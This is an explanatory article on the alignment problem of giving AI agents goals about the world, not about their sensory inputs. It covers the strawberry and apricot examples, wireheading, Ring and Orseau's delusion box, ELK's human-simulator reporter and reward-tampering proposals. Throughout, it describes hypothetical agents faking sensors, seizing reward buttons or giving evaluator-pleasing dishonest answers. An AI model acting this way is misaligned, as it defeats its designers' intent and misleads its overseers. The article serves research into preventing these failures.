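# Identifying Causal Goal Concepts from Sensory Data

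## The problem and its 2016 statement

Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. In the standard example, a teacher wants an AI to do something with strawberries, so the teacher holds objects up to a webcam one at a time and labels each as a strawberry or not. The AI receives only the pixels and labels, and has to form a goal from them. The teacher hopes for a goal about strawberries, but a goal about pictures of strawberries would fit the same examples, and an AI with that goal could achieve it by propping a photograph in front of the camera.

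The problem got its name on 14 April 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. The page is under 400 words and relies on a few terms.

Sense data are all of an agent's inputs, including pixels, other sensor readings, and reward signals, which are numbers that measure how well a learning system is doing. The strawberry is a latent variable, a quantity that the agent does not observe and has to infer from its effects. To infer it, the agent needs a world model, an internal representation of what causes its sense data and how its actions change those causes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) writes a world model as a pair (p, T). The distribution p relates hidden states of the world, z, to the observations they produce, x. The rule T gives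 the probability of each next hidden state, given the current state and the agent's action. A strawberry on the pedestal and a good photograph of one taped over the lens are different values of z that produce nearly the same x.

A sensory goal concept is a condition on x, such as "the webcam shows a strawberry". A causal goal concept, which many writers call an environmental goal, is a condition on z, such as "there is a strawberry on the pedestal". In Yudkowsky's phrasing, the teacher means to convey that a "proximal cause" of the pixels is a strawberry. "Proximal" matters because the pixels have many causes. The farm that grew the strawberry comes before it in the causal chain, and the teacher's label comes after it. A goal can therefore be about the world but about the wrong part of it, a difficulty Yudkowsky discusses at more length in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016).

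The question's parent page on Arbital, *identify goal concept*, limits it to requests like "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". Whether the AI mugs somebody to get the strawberry is a separate problem, and so is any philosophical doubt about what the word should mean.

### Why pixels are not enough

Yudkowsky treated this as a safety problem because, he argued, an advanced agent could satisfy almost no human goal just by arranging to see certain pixels. His one-line summary gives the example of showing an AI healthy patients to teach it to cure cancer. The AI receives a pattern from a webcam, but the goal concerns the patients. The image is useful as evidence of what the person wants only while its link to the patients holds. A weak system can't break that link, but a stronger one has more ways to produce the image, some of them much easier than curing anybody.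 Exceptions are hard to find, since even a person who wants a pretty picture on a screen wants it on the physical screen, not in the AI's input.

Yudkowsky also described a "toy" version of the problem, which he still considered pretty difficult. It calls for an algorithm that meets five conditions.

- (a) The machine has a causal model of its environment. This rules out an ordinary image classifier, which maps pixels to labels and need not represent anything behind the pixels that a goal could refer to.
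- (b) It can learn concepts at any level of that model, sense data included. Otherwise a programmer could win by restricting the vocabulary so that the machine cannot form the concept "strawberry picture" at all.
- (c) It can learn a goal concept and pursue it. A system that only recognises strawberries never acts, so its behaviour gives no sign of which concept it would act on.
- (d) It has the potential to spoof its own senses or make fake objects. Plenty of machines handle real objects only because they have no way to fake one, and this condition excludes success of that kind.
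- (e) With spoofing available, it still pursues only the causal version of the goal. Accuracy on labelled examples does not count as evidence here; the designers have to watch what the machine does when cheating is an option.

Conditions (b) and (d) contribute most to the problem because together they let the machine learn the wrong goal and then act on it.

### The apricot problem

Arbital's companion page, *Environmental goals*, states the problem in a form that somebody could program. A person wants one apricot on a plate. The AI gets video from a camera, plus a reward each time a human observer sees an apricot on the plate and presses a button. The observer is the grader, meaning the person, program or model that scores an AI's behaviour during training or testing. Reward coincides with a real apricot on the plate until the AI can make easily produced fakes that fool the observer, get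 control of the button, change what a button press does to its input, or take over the reward channel directly.

In the formal version, E₁ to Eₙ are latent variables that describe the environment at a given time. E₁ is the goal, and equals 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. S is the agent's main percept, which corresponds to the camera and is a complicated function of the environment. A is the agent's action. R is the reward channel, a simple percept that depends on the environment and the action. The next state of the environment depends on the current state and on A.

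During an initial training phase, the designers clamp A to a limited range, say 0 to 0.5. Within that range, only some of the variables, E₁ to Eₘ, change. The others stay at zero, and while they do, R equals E₁, so the reward tracks apricots perfectly. When the range later widens, some of these other variables can take values that yield reward with no apricot on the plate, and this reward is easier to get.

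Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Suppose A sets the force of a robot arm, and E₂ stands for "something other than the observer presses the button". Each row gives the result of repeating one action 100 times.

| Action (invented example) | Possible in training? | Apricots | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2: arm stays still | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4: short reach for an apricot | yes | 60 | 60 |
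| 0.7: long reach for an apricot | no | 80 | 80 |
| 0.9: arm hits the button (E₂ = 1) | no | 0 | 95 |

In training, an agent that maximises R and an agent that maximises E₁ both settle on 0.4 and collect 60 rewards, so no amount of data from that range can distinguish them. Once the clamp is removed, the R-maximiser moves to 0.9 and the plate stays empty, while the E₁-maximiser moves to 0.7. The R-maximiser now collects 95 rewards and the E₁-maximiser 80, so a designer who read only the reward log would wrongly keep the R-maximiser.

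Arbital predicts that current training methods would produce the agent that ends up at 0.9, though in 2016 nobody had run the test. A solution has to behave as if it wanted E₁ to be 1 and get better at this as its options grow. Switching off learning after training would hold the agent at 0.4 and 60 apricots, but this does not count as a solution because the aim is a method that still works for much more capable agents.

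The same aim explains why the agent must eventually be able to interfere with every sensor. If the example included a scale under the plate that read 1 exactly when the plate held an apricot, and no action could affect the scale in any other way, an agent that chose 0.7 might be pursuing either apricots or the scale reading. The experiment could not distinguish the two goals, and its apparent success would depend on a guarantee that the designers built into the toy world. The full problem therefore includes actions that interfere with later percepts, such as placing a TV screen in front of a camera. An alarm that reports tampering with the reward does not solve the problem, because the alarm is another input that the agent must at some point become able to interfere with.

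This stipulation is too strict for a weak machine. A warehouse robot may never be able to disturb a scale bolted beneath its tray, so a goal about the scale's reading could work well for years. The stipulation matters when designers hope to use the same method for agents whose abilities they cannot list in advance.

### Wireheading and the delusion box

An agent is wireheading when it obtains reward or pleasing observations by interfering with the channel that delivers them. The word goes back to 1954 experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking natural rewards like food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task.

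Hitting the button in the apricot example is wireheading, but making a plastic apricot is not, or not quite, because the camera, the button and the wire all work as designed and only the observer is wrong. Reward-seeking, in which a system changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards, is milder still and needs no tampering or fakes. An agent with the right causal goal would have no reason to do any of these in place of the task. But a designer could stop every case of wireheading and still have an agent that makes plastic fruit.

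Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), isolated the issue by giving an agent complete control over its input. Their delusion box is a function d that sits between the environment and the agent. The environment produces an observation oᵉ, the agent receives d(a, oᵉ), and the agent writes d as part of its action a. They worked out which kinds of idealised agent would use the box.

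A reward-maximising agent programs the box to output the top reward of 1 forever. It does so once its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r̄), if not earlier, where r̄ is the reward it expects without the box. If r̄ is 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. An agent with a fixed goal also uses the box. Ring and Orseau made its goal a function of observations only, which is a strictly sensory goal concept, so the agent feeds itself the shortest string of observations that counts as success. An agent that seeks correct predictions feeds itself something predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, has reason to avoid constant use of the box, because it cannot learn about the outside world from faked input.

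These arguments concern agents with unlimited computing power and leave open what a trained system would do. They also show that the box is a limited test, because the knowledge-seeking agent keeps observing the world out of something like curiosity, without having a goal about strawberries or any other particular thing.

### Later versions of the question

In July 2016 MIRI made the problem one of eight in a new research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and colleagues, 2016), and called it "generalizable environmental goals". MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, described it as the search for systems that robustly pursue goals about the state of the environment, not about their sensory data. The agenda's example uses a sandwich, where Arbital's used fruit. A camera, a scale and a human with a button all help to teach a system to put food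 in a room. The system then finds an object that weighs the right amount and looks like a sandwich from where the camera and the human are. Nothing in the training data distinguishes this object from a real sandwich.

Taylor and colleagues doubted that ever more elaborate sensors would keep working against highly capable systems. They wanted a system that would score the plan "fool all sensors at once" low even if it found that plan. This changed the question from which concept a learner acquires to which objective its designers should write down. They sketched a candidate utility function over the system's world model. They also broadened the problem by suggesting that all reward hacking stems from a failure to specify suitable environmental goals.

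Both 2016 versions assume that people know what they mean by "strawberry" and that the thing exists. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, dropped that assumption in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He took the name from posts by Abram Demski, whose *Stable Pointers to Value II* discusses the MIRI agenda's version of the problem. Wentworth models a person as an agent who maximises expected utility, where utility depends mostly on latent variables in the person's own world model. These variables represent things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which people care about rather than the light that reaches their eyes. People also care about the variables' true values rather than their own estimates, and this includes the happiness of strangers they will never meet. Yet the variables belong to the person's model and may match nothing outside it. Someone who values the happiness of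 ghosts wants actual ghosts to be happy, but an AI can't bring that about if ghosts don't exist.

The pointers problem is to define what it means for something in the world, or in another agent's model, to correspond to a given latent variable, and to find which things do, if any. An AI that adopts a person's model may predict the world badly, but an AI with a better model of its own may have no variable that matches what the person values. Wentworth thought there was hope in some cases. The word "tree", for example, picks out a pattern that recurs across the Earth and helps with prediction, so even an alien could find it. The same is presumably true of strawberries. His version of the problem matters more for values such as happiness, which are harder to identify than examples about strawberries, apricots and sandwiches suggest.

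Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone, which MIRI keeps on its website. In item 18 he argues that a reward signal is never a reliable ground truth about whether an AI did what its operators wanted, because deceiving or replacing the operators also produces high reward. In item 19 he broadens the open problem into an objection to the whole method of training. He writes that nobody knows how to use loss functions (the error scores that training drives down), sensory inputs or rewards to make anything inside an AI point at particular things in the environment. He adds that no known function of webcam input guarantees that whenever the webcam shows the right things, the people outside it are safe.

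The webcam argument is hard to dispute. A stream of pixels leaves most of the world undetermined, so any stream is compatible with some terrible world, and a powerful agent with a purely sensory goal would be dangerous. But the argument doesn't show that training produces purely sensory goals. Yudkowsky concedes that a system's goal could come to point at the environment by accident, and that humans "ended up pointing to their environments at least partially", alongside many motives directed inward. He objects that nobody can make this happen on purpose.

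*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives eight team members' reactions to the list. Item 18 was among the points they agreed with most. They labelled item 19 "Pointers problem" and published two comments on it. One person agreed, apart from an objection from shard theory, a research programme on how human learning produces values about real things. The other accepted that no principled method existed, but also saw no great examples of failure, and thought there was no justification for high confidence that it would not work.

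## Why labelled examples favour the wrong concept

A label is an event in the world, and it has causes of its own. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky traces them for the task of getting a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam. One person, User1, chooses objects and puts them on the pedestal. Another, User2, watches and presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. The chain behind a positive label is:

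strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 takes it to the pedestal → strawberry is on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 classifies it → User2 presses the button

The teachers mean the strawberry on the pedestal, but the button press at the end is the AI's only evidence of which cases count. Several other concepts also fit the training cases well, such as things that come from strawberry farms, things that make User2 think of strawberries, and any events that end in a button press. These are all causal goal concepts, but they pick out the wrong part of the causal chain.

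### Why downstream concepts fit better

Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Nothing about strawberries, farms or even User2's beliefs explains that label. To predict it, the AI has to learn that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control-room floor. Similarly, if a few convincing plastic strawberries get into the training set and User2 labels them as strawberries, the most accurate boundary has to include a model of what makes a person believe something is a strawberry.

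Strawberries affect the button through User2's eyes, judgement and hand, so a concept about force on the button already accounts for them, as well as for the slips and fakes that a concept about strawberries misses. Yudkowsky concludes that for a learner that understands the whole chain, the best model of the labels is always "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed".

A weaker learner might settle on strawberries because it can't yet model User2, in which case testing it wouldn't reveal the danger. Yudkowsky calls this a context disaster, meaning that a method works during development and fails once the AI becomes more capable.

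The AI can't settle the matter by experiment either. If it is unsure whether the goal is "whatever makes User2 think of a strawberry" or "whatever presses the button", it can send a small robot to press the button while the pedestal is empty. The label comes back positive, which favours the button. If it makes a plastic strawberry to test whether fakes count, User2 presses the button, so the AI concludes that they do. Both results correctly show what produces a positive label, but they mislead the AI about what the teachers meant, because the experiments interfere with the labelling process that was supposed to convey it.

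Yudkowsky therefore suggests that the AI should ask which concept the teachers meant, using words or detailed descriptions of hypothetical cases. The hard part is noticing that the examples fit more than one concept. *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates this with an old machine-learning fable about a network that was trained to recognise tanks but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones, because all the photographs of tanks were taken on sunny days. Standard query methods look for the exact boundary of a concept that the system already has. Using them, this network might show its user random pixels at middling brightness, get the label "not a tank" each time, and conclude that tanks are very bright. It would never ask whether the user meant tanks or sunshine. Even when the AI asks a good question, it could mislead the person answering if it is capable enough.

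Another remedy is to make the AI stay close to the examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes a concept that is simple but admits as few cases as possible. If a teacher accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28, the simplest rule is "odd numbers", which also includes −1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and much narrower. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it only lists the examples, so the AI could make nothing new. Conservative planning applies the same idea to methods, so an AI whose examples all came from one supermarket would return there for the same brand.

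A narrow concept would rule out many plastic strawberries and button-pressing robots, though it would also make the AI less useful. Nobody would have to think of every bad case in advance. An AI that learns to avoid burritos with botulinum toxin may still make one with ricin, whereas a narrow concept drawn around five wholesome burritos might exclude both. But a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one, so the boundary has to go around the causes of the images. Conservatism therefore assumes that part of the problem it is meant to help with is already solved. It also doesn't correct wrong labels, because if the scarf counts as a positive example, a concept that covers all the positives has to cover the scarf. Arbital adds that strong optimisation might find a dangerous case even inside a narrow boundary.

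### What wrong labels cost

How much a learner gains by modelling User2 depends on how often User2 makes mistakes and on how long a description the extra model needs. One standard way to weigh the two is to add the number of bits needed to state a concept to the number needed to record the labels once the concept is given. The learner prefers the concept with the lowest total.

As an illustration, suppose that 1% of the labels are wrong, and that a good model of User2 predicts exactly which ones. To the "real strawberry" concept these errors look like random noise. The cheapest code for noise at a known 1% rate spends about 0.0145 bits on each correct label and 6.64 bits on each wrong one, for an average of:

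−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.081 bits per case

That comes to 81 bits over 1,000 cases and about 8,080 bits over 100,000. The "button press" concept needs none of these bits because it predicts every label, but it takes longer to state. The strawberry concept therefore has the advantage only while 0.081 times the number of cases is smaller than this extra length. The table shows where the advantage shifts to the "button press" concept.

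| Extra length of the button concept (invented) | Break-even at 1% predictable errors | Break-even at 0.1% predictable errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 bits: the agent must build a model of User2 | about 24,800 cases | about 175,000 cases |
| 50 bits: the agent already has one and only has to refer to it | about 620 cases | about 4,400 cases |

The second row is more worrying for advanced systems, because an agent that deals with people will model them anyway. Cutting errors by a factor of ten allows only about seven times as many cases. The strawberry concept does much better if the errors are truly random. Neither concept can then predict them, so both need the 0.081 bits, and the shorter one wins however much data there is.

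Real data sets contain predictable errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of 400,000 labelled documents and finds frequent errors that run in the same direction because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A model trained on these labels learns the mistaken convention and applies it with high confidence. Software that looks for errors by comparing labels with a model's predictions therefore fails, and people have to check the documents themselves. The model has learned the labellers' category boundaries instead of the intended ones, though this falls well short of learning a theory of their psychology.

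Some evidence goes against this. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) builds on a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues, who trained a GPT-4-level model using only labels from a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model did better than its teacher and recovered a substantial part of the gap between them, although its training rewarded it for matching the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. Some theorists credit the student's greater capacity, others a stronger penalty on complexity, and others early stopping, which ends training before the student has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. The last two explanations fit the bit-counting picture, in which a learner under pressure to stay simple leaves the errors out. They are less reassuring about a system that trains for longer and already has a model of its teacher.

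### Perfect labels leave a tie

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study the same difficulty in a system that answers questions. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. A model called the predictor takes a camera feed and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show. People then choose plans whose predicted video looks good. Some of those plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering, or it could not predict the video, so the designers train a second component to read the predictor's internal state. This component, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

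This training could produce two different reporters. The direct translator locates the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and outputs that. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding a training strategy that gets an AI to report the information it represents internally, which here means getting the direct translator.

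Christiano and colleagues agree with Yudkowsky that any systematic error in the labels favours the human simulator. If an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples, the error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000. They think designers could get it that low by penalising only answers that a person confidently judges to be wrong, training an AI critic to point out possible mistakes, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the result. They worry most that the two reporters give identical answers throughout training even when the labels contain no errors. The labels then can't distinguish them, and the outcome depends on which one the learning process happens to favour.

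To shift that balance, Yudkowsky suggests an algorithm that relates the object on the pedestal to the label without passing through its model of User2 or of the button. He thinks this might be feasible with modern machine learning, but he expects the algorithm to get around the restriction. It may start to use very complicated properties of the object that amount to a description of how User2 would react to it. He calls this a nearest unblocked strategy, the closest substitute that a prohibition does not cover.

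The ELK version penalises a reporter for using things the predictor works out late, such as the final video. The direct translator can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the simulator usually has to wait to find out whether a person would notice. Christiano and colleagues found an exception. A careful robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and steals the diamond only if this works. Once the camera is rigged, nobody will believe there was a theft, but it is not yet settled whether one will happen. A reporter that says the diamond is safe as soon as it can show either that this is true or that people will think so can therefore answer sooner than an honest reporter, but its answer is wrong if the robber then takes the diamond.

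The other obvious remedy is to limit complexity. Yudkowsky proposes freezing the strawberry concept at its current complexity once the AI has learned it well enough, or using a causal model too coarse to fit a theory of User2 inside that concept. In the SmartVault, too, the direct translator should be simpler than the simulator, since it needs only a kind of dictionary, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts diverge from human ones. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, "there is a person in the room" may take a very long definition, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. The extra length in the bit-counting example can then become negative, so that the wrong concept is favoured even with perfect labels.

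The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar failure in a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that fit the video.

These counterexamples are worst cases, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. A strawberry is also much easier to define than the contents of an alien physics, so a complexity limit may well work for strawberries and fail for other goals.

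### Judging imaginary cases

Abram Demski's objection in *Stable Pointers to Value II* applies even without mistaken labels or a model of the labeller. He imagines a system that first learns a model of the world purely by prediction, then learns a classifier over that model's states. The designers show it examples of bridge-building. Such a classifier would not classify a video of a bridge as bridge-building.

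However, "building a bridge" might mean "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building when they trained this system". That hypothesis fits every example by definition, including the mislabelled ones. The designers could rule out the video trick by adding a negative example with a television in front of the camera, but they can't rule out this hypothesis the same way, because they would have to label the same example both positive and negative.

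Demski proposes that people should judge the system's hypotheses as well as its examples, perhaps by classifying made-up cases. Some of these cases could be set in worlds where nobody evaluates anything. A bridge built in such a world is still a bridge, but nobody has labelled it, so the two hypotheses give different answers. However, the system would have to describe these worlds in terms that people understand, which is a large unsolved problem if its concepts differ from human ones.

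The proposal also fails to rule out a close variant of the bad hypothesis. Someone in the real world still reads and judges each description, so "whatever people would call a bridge if they read the description" fits all the new answers. This is again the human simulator, which agrees with the intended concept until a description misleads its readers.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the difference between a true answer and a convincing one using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what affects what. Some nodes are chance variables, such as whether a piece of code is correct. A decision node D represents the agent's answer, and the arrows into it show what the agent can observe. A utility node U represents the training score, which is 1 if the agent's answer matches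 an evaluator E's best guess at the truth and 0 otherwise.

An agent in this setting is a rule that gives a policy for every distribution, that is, for every way in which the probabilities in the diagram might change. It is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy gets the highest possible expected utility on each of them. Honesty depends on what the agent believes. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

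Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes),

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman makes an honest call that isn't true.

The paper has one theorem for fallible evaluators and one for perfect evaluators. The first applies when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, meaning that in some situation the agent can see that the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Every robustly capable agent is then dishonest and gives the evaluator's answer. The plastic strawberry is an example. With invented numbers, an agent might judge that a shiny fruit has a 10% chance of being real and a 90% chance of passing as real. The answer "real" scores with probability 0.9 and "fake" with probability 0.1, so the best policy is to say "real". Random errors in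 1% of cases would not have this effect, because the evaluator's most likely verdict would still be the truth.

The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator that is perfect on the training distributions but makes mistakes on at least one other distribution. A training strategy is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. If the strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

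The proof uses two utility functions, one that rewards true answers and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The evaluator is right on every training distribution, so the same policies are best for both. An agent that maximises agreement on every distribution therefore also gets the top score for truth in training, and an indifferent strategy may output that agent. On the distribution where the evaluator errs, the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

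The argument depends mainly on indifference, meaning that developers have no idea which of two equally successful agents they will get. It follows quickly that they may get the bad one, but the theorem gives no probability for that and allows the honest agent as well. In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues apply the result to any feedback-based strategy that uses only behaviour, which goes further than the formal statement. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can use feedback based only on behaviour and still reliably favour one kind of solution.

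Other assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. The agent and the developers use the same set of variables, so their concepts match, and each question clearly refers to one variable. The evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only because it can't see everything. The theorem on learnable mistakes holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility node, provided that the best policy changes with the circumstances and that the agent's answer affects the score directly, not through other variables.

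### From honest answers to goals

The definition of honesty has no direct counterpart for an agent that fetches strawberries, but the impossibility proof depends on a lemma about utility functions in general. In the strawberry case, "a strawberry on the pedestal" takes the place of "a true answer", and "the button is pressed" takes the place of "agreement with the evaluator". If the same policies are best for both goals throughout training, but in some new situation the best way to get the button pressed leaves the pedestal empty, then an indifferent strategy may produce an agent that tries to get the button pressed. The apricot toy problem has this form.

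The theorem on learnable mistakes applies less well. It excludes decisions that change the world before the score arrives, such as fetching a strawberry. It therefore covers an agent that judges a plastic strawberry somebody else made, but not an agent that makes its own. This exclusion helps the pessimists, but it also helps their opponents, because an agent that can't act on the world can't seize the button.

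The impossibility theorem is most useful to designers of training strategies as a list of premises to break. One premise is that training never separates the two goals. Designers could break this one by planting fakes that fool User2 and taking the label from User1, who knows what is on the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues considered this for the SmartVault, with a person who tampers with the camera and then labels the result. The method defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates the most careful observer possible. That observer would catch any trick a person could think of, though not one that relies on physics unknown to people.

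*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is a more recent attempt along these lines. It trains a language model under evaluators ranging from poor to good, and tells the model how good each one is. In deployment, the model is prompted for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would reward. Training includes no ideal evaluator, so success depends on how the model extrapolates from the evaluators it was trained under. It might learn that better evaluators come closer to the truth, or only that they are harder to fool.

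Designers can also remove the indifference by finding a reason to expect one agent over the other. The penalties on size, speed and downstream variables were attempts at this. Feedback based on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, would be another, and Friedl and colleagues list it as future work. Removing the system's ability to act doesn't help, since by their account the results also apply to non-agentic designs such as Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI. The theorem leaves open whether ELK has a solution that works regardless of how the predictor computes its predictions, because such a solution could use the predictor's internals. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%.

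## Defining the goal inside the agent's world model

Designers who can't rely on labels could write the goal down themselves, as a condition on the agent's world model. The delusion box shows why a condition on the agent's input won't do. Ring and Orseau derive their threshold for a reward-maximising agent by comparing its prospects with the box and without it. If P is the agent's probability that the box exists, using it is worth at least P, since the top reward is 1. Honest work brings an expected reward of r̄ if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't. The box is therefore the better choice once

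P > P·r̄ + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r̄).

With P = 0.8 and r̄ = 0.6, the box is worth at least 0.8 and honest work at most 0.68. The 0.68 is generous because it assumes that honest work earns the top reward in every world without a box. If a box exists, exploration can also push P close to 1. Ring and Orseau call this an argument, not a proof, but its conclusion is hard to avoid while the agent calculates utility from its observations, because an observation the agent wrote itself then counts as much as a real one.

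### Hibbard's two steps

Bill Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that artificial agents calculate utility from their model of the world rather than directly from their observations, much as people do. An owner whose dogs are out of sight in the kitchen still cares whether they are happy, and judges this from a mental model of the kitchen. Watching a film on television changes what the owner sees but doesn't change that judgement.

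The agent first infers a model. Given its history h of actions and observations, it picks the most probable program q that could have produced the observations, with a preference for short programs. It then calculates utility over the model's internal states:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the model's hidden states, P(z | h, q) is the probability of that history given what the agent has done and seen, and u_q(h, z) is its utility. Observations now matter as evidence about z.

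The simpler of Hibbard's two examples has a hidden bit, s, that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random one. The agent sees s through an observation bit, o. At each step it guesses the next value of s, and it can also switch on a delusion box that sets o to any value the agent chooses. The agent's utility is 1 when its previous guess equals "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise.

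At first the agent follows a separate training utility that makes it learn about its environment. It switches the box on for a step or two, switches it off, and finds that o returns to its old value. Something other than o must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a variable s distinct from o. The phrase in the utility function then matches s, and the agent starts to pursue its real goal. It can predict s with certainty on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it loses track of s and averages 0.5.

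If the utility function had compared the guess with o, the agent could have used the box to copy each guess into o and scored 1 every time. Hibbard's version removes that gain, but it doesn't make the agent value observation for its own sake. Observing with the box off once every four steps is enough to earn 0.875, and the agent could leave the box on for the other three without lowering its score. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model has no need to keep observing. His two examples are demonstrations, and he does not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid the box.

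The matching step is the difficult part. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must contain a description that will later match something in the model. In the example, a short phrase is enough because the model has only a few variables. For the physical world, Hibbard suggests descriptions built from text, images and recordings, and gives the example "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist and leaves out the details, but for a goal about strawberries, most of the difficulty is in those details. For example, if the description consists of photographs, the closest match in the model may be the camera image rather than the strawberries.

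The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to spare the designer from writing the utility function. Their agent starts with a range of possible utility functions over states of the world and treats each reward as evidence about which one is right. On its own, this doesn't stop wireheading, as their chess example shows. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and it considers two utility functions:

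| Utility function | Agent's probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁: losing is bad (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂: losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to read +1. A loss would have brought −1 under u₁, so the agent rules out u₁ and concludes that losing was the goal all along. It therefore values the plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position. It has tampered with the evidence to get an easier goal. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint, such an agent values every action at its expected reward, as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

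Their constraint compares two predictions. B(r | s) is the agent's probability of reading reward r in state s, including the effects of any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability that its beliefs about utility functions alone give to r. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. The rigged loss fails, because the agent is certain to read +1 while its beliefs about utility give +1 a probability of only 1/3. An honest loss passes, but is worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(+1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

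The underlying principle is that a decision to look for evidence shouldn't change what the agent expects to conclude. Seeing milk in the fridge is evidence that there is milk inside, but deciding to open the fridge isn't evidence either way. Holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes breaks this rule. Under the constraint, the value of an action reduces to Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), summed over states and utility functions. The reward reading no longer appears in this formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it, but it can still learn from the rewards it actually receives.

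Everitt and Hutter also ran a simulation with 20 states, some of which had rigged sensors. The ordinary reward-maximiser always went to a state where the sensor showed the top reward of 3. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states whose sensors were not rigged. To set up that agent's beliefs, the designers had to supply two well-chosen states they knew were free of tampering.

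The result covers one action followed by one reward, and it removes the incentive to wirehead but does not rule out accidents. For instance, both utility functions predict 0 in the neutral position, so a sensor stuck at 0 would pass the test there. The result also assumes that the person giving the reward sees the true state. If that person mistakes a plastic apricot for a real one, the reward is wrong before it reaches the wire, and the theorem does not prevent that error. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) adds that designers still need a way to represent states of the world and a reasonable prior over utility functions.

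### What an agent can gain by tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to identify the assumptions such proposals depend on. An agent can have an incentive to change a variable only if arrows lead from its action through that variable to its reward, though such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists.

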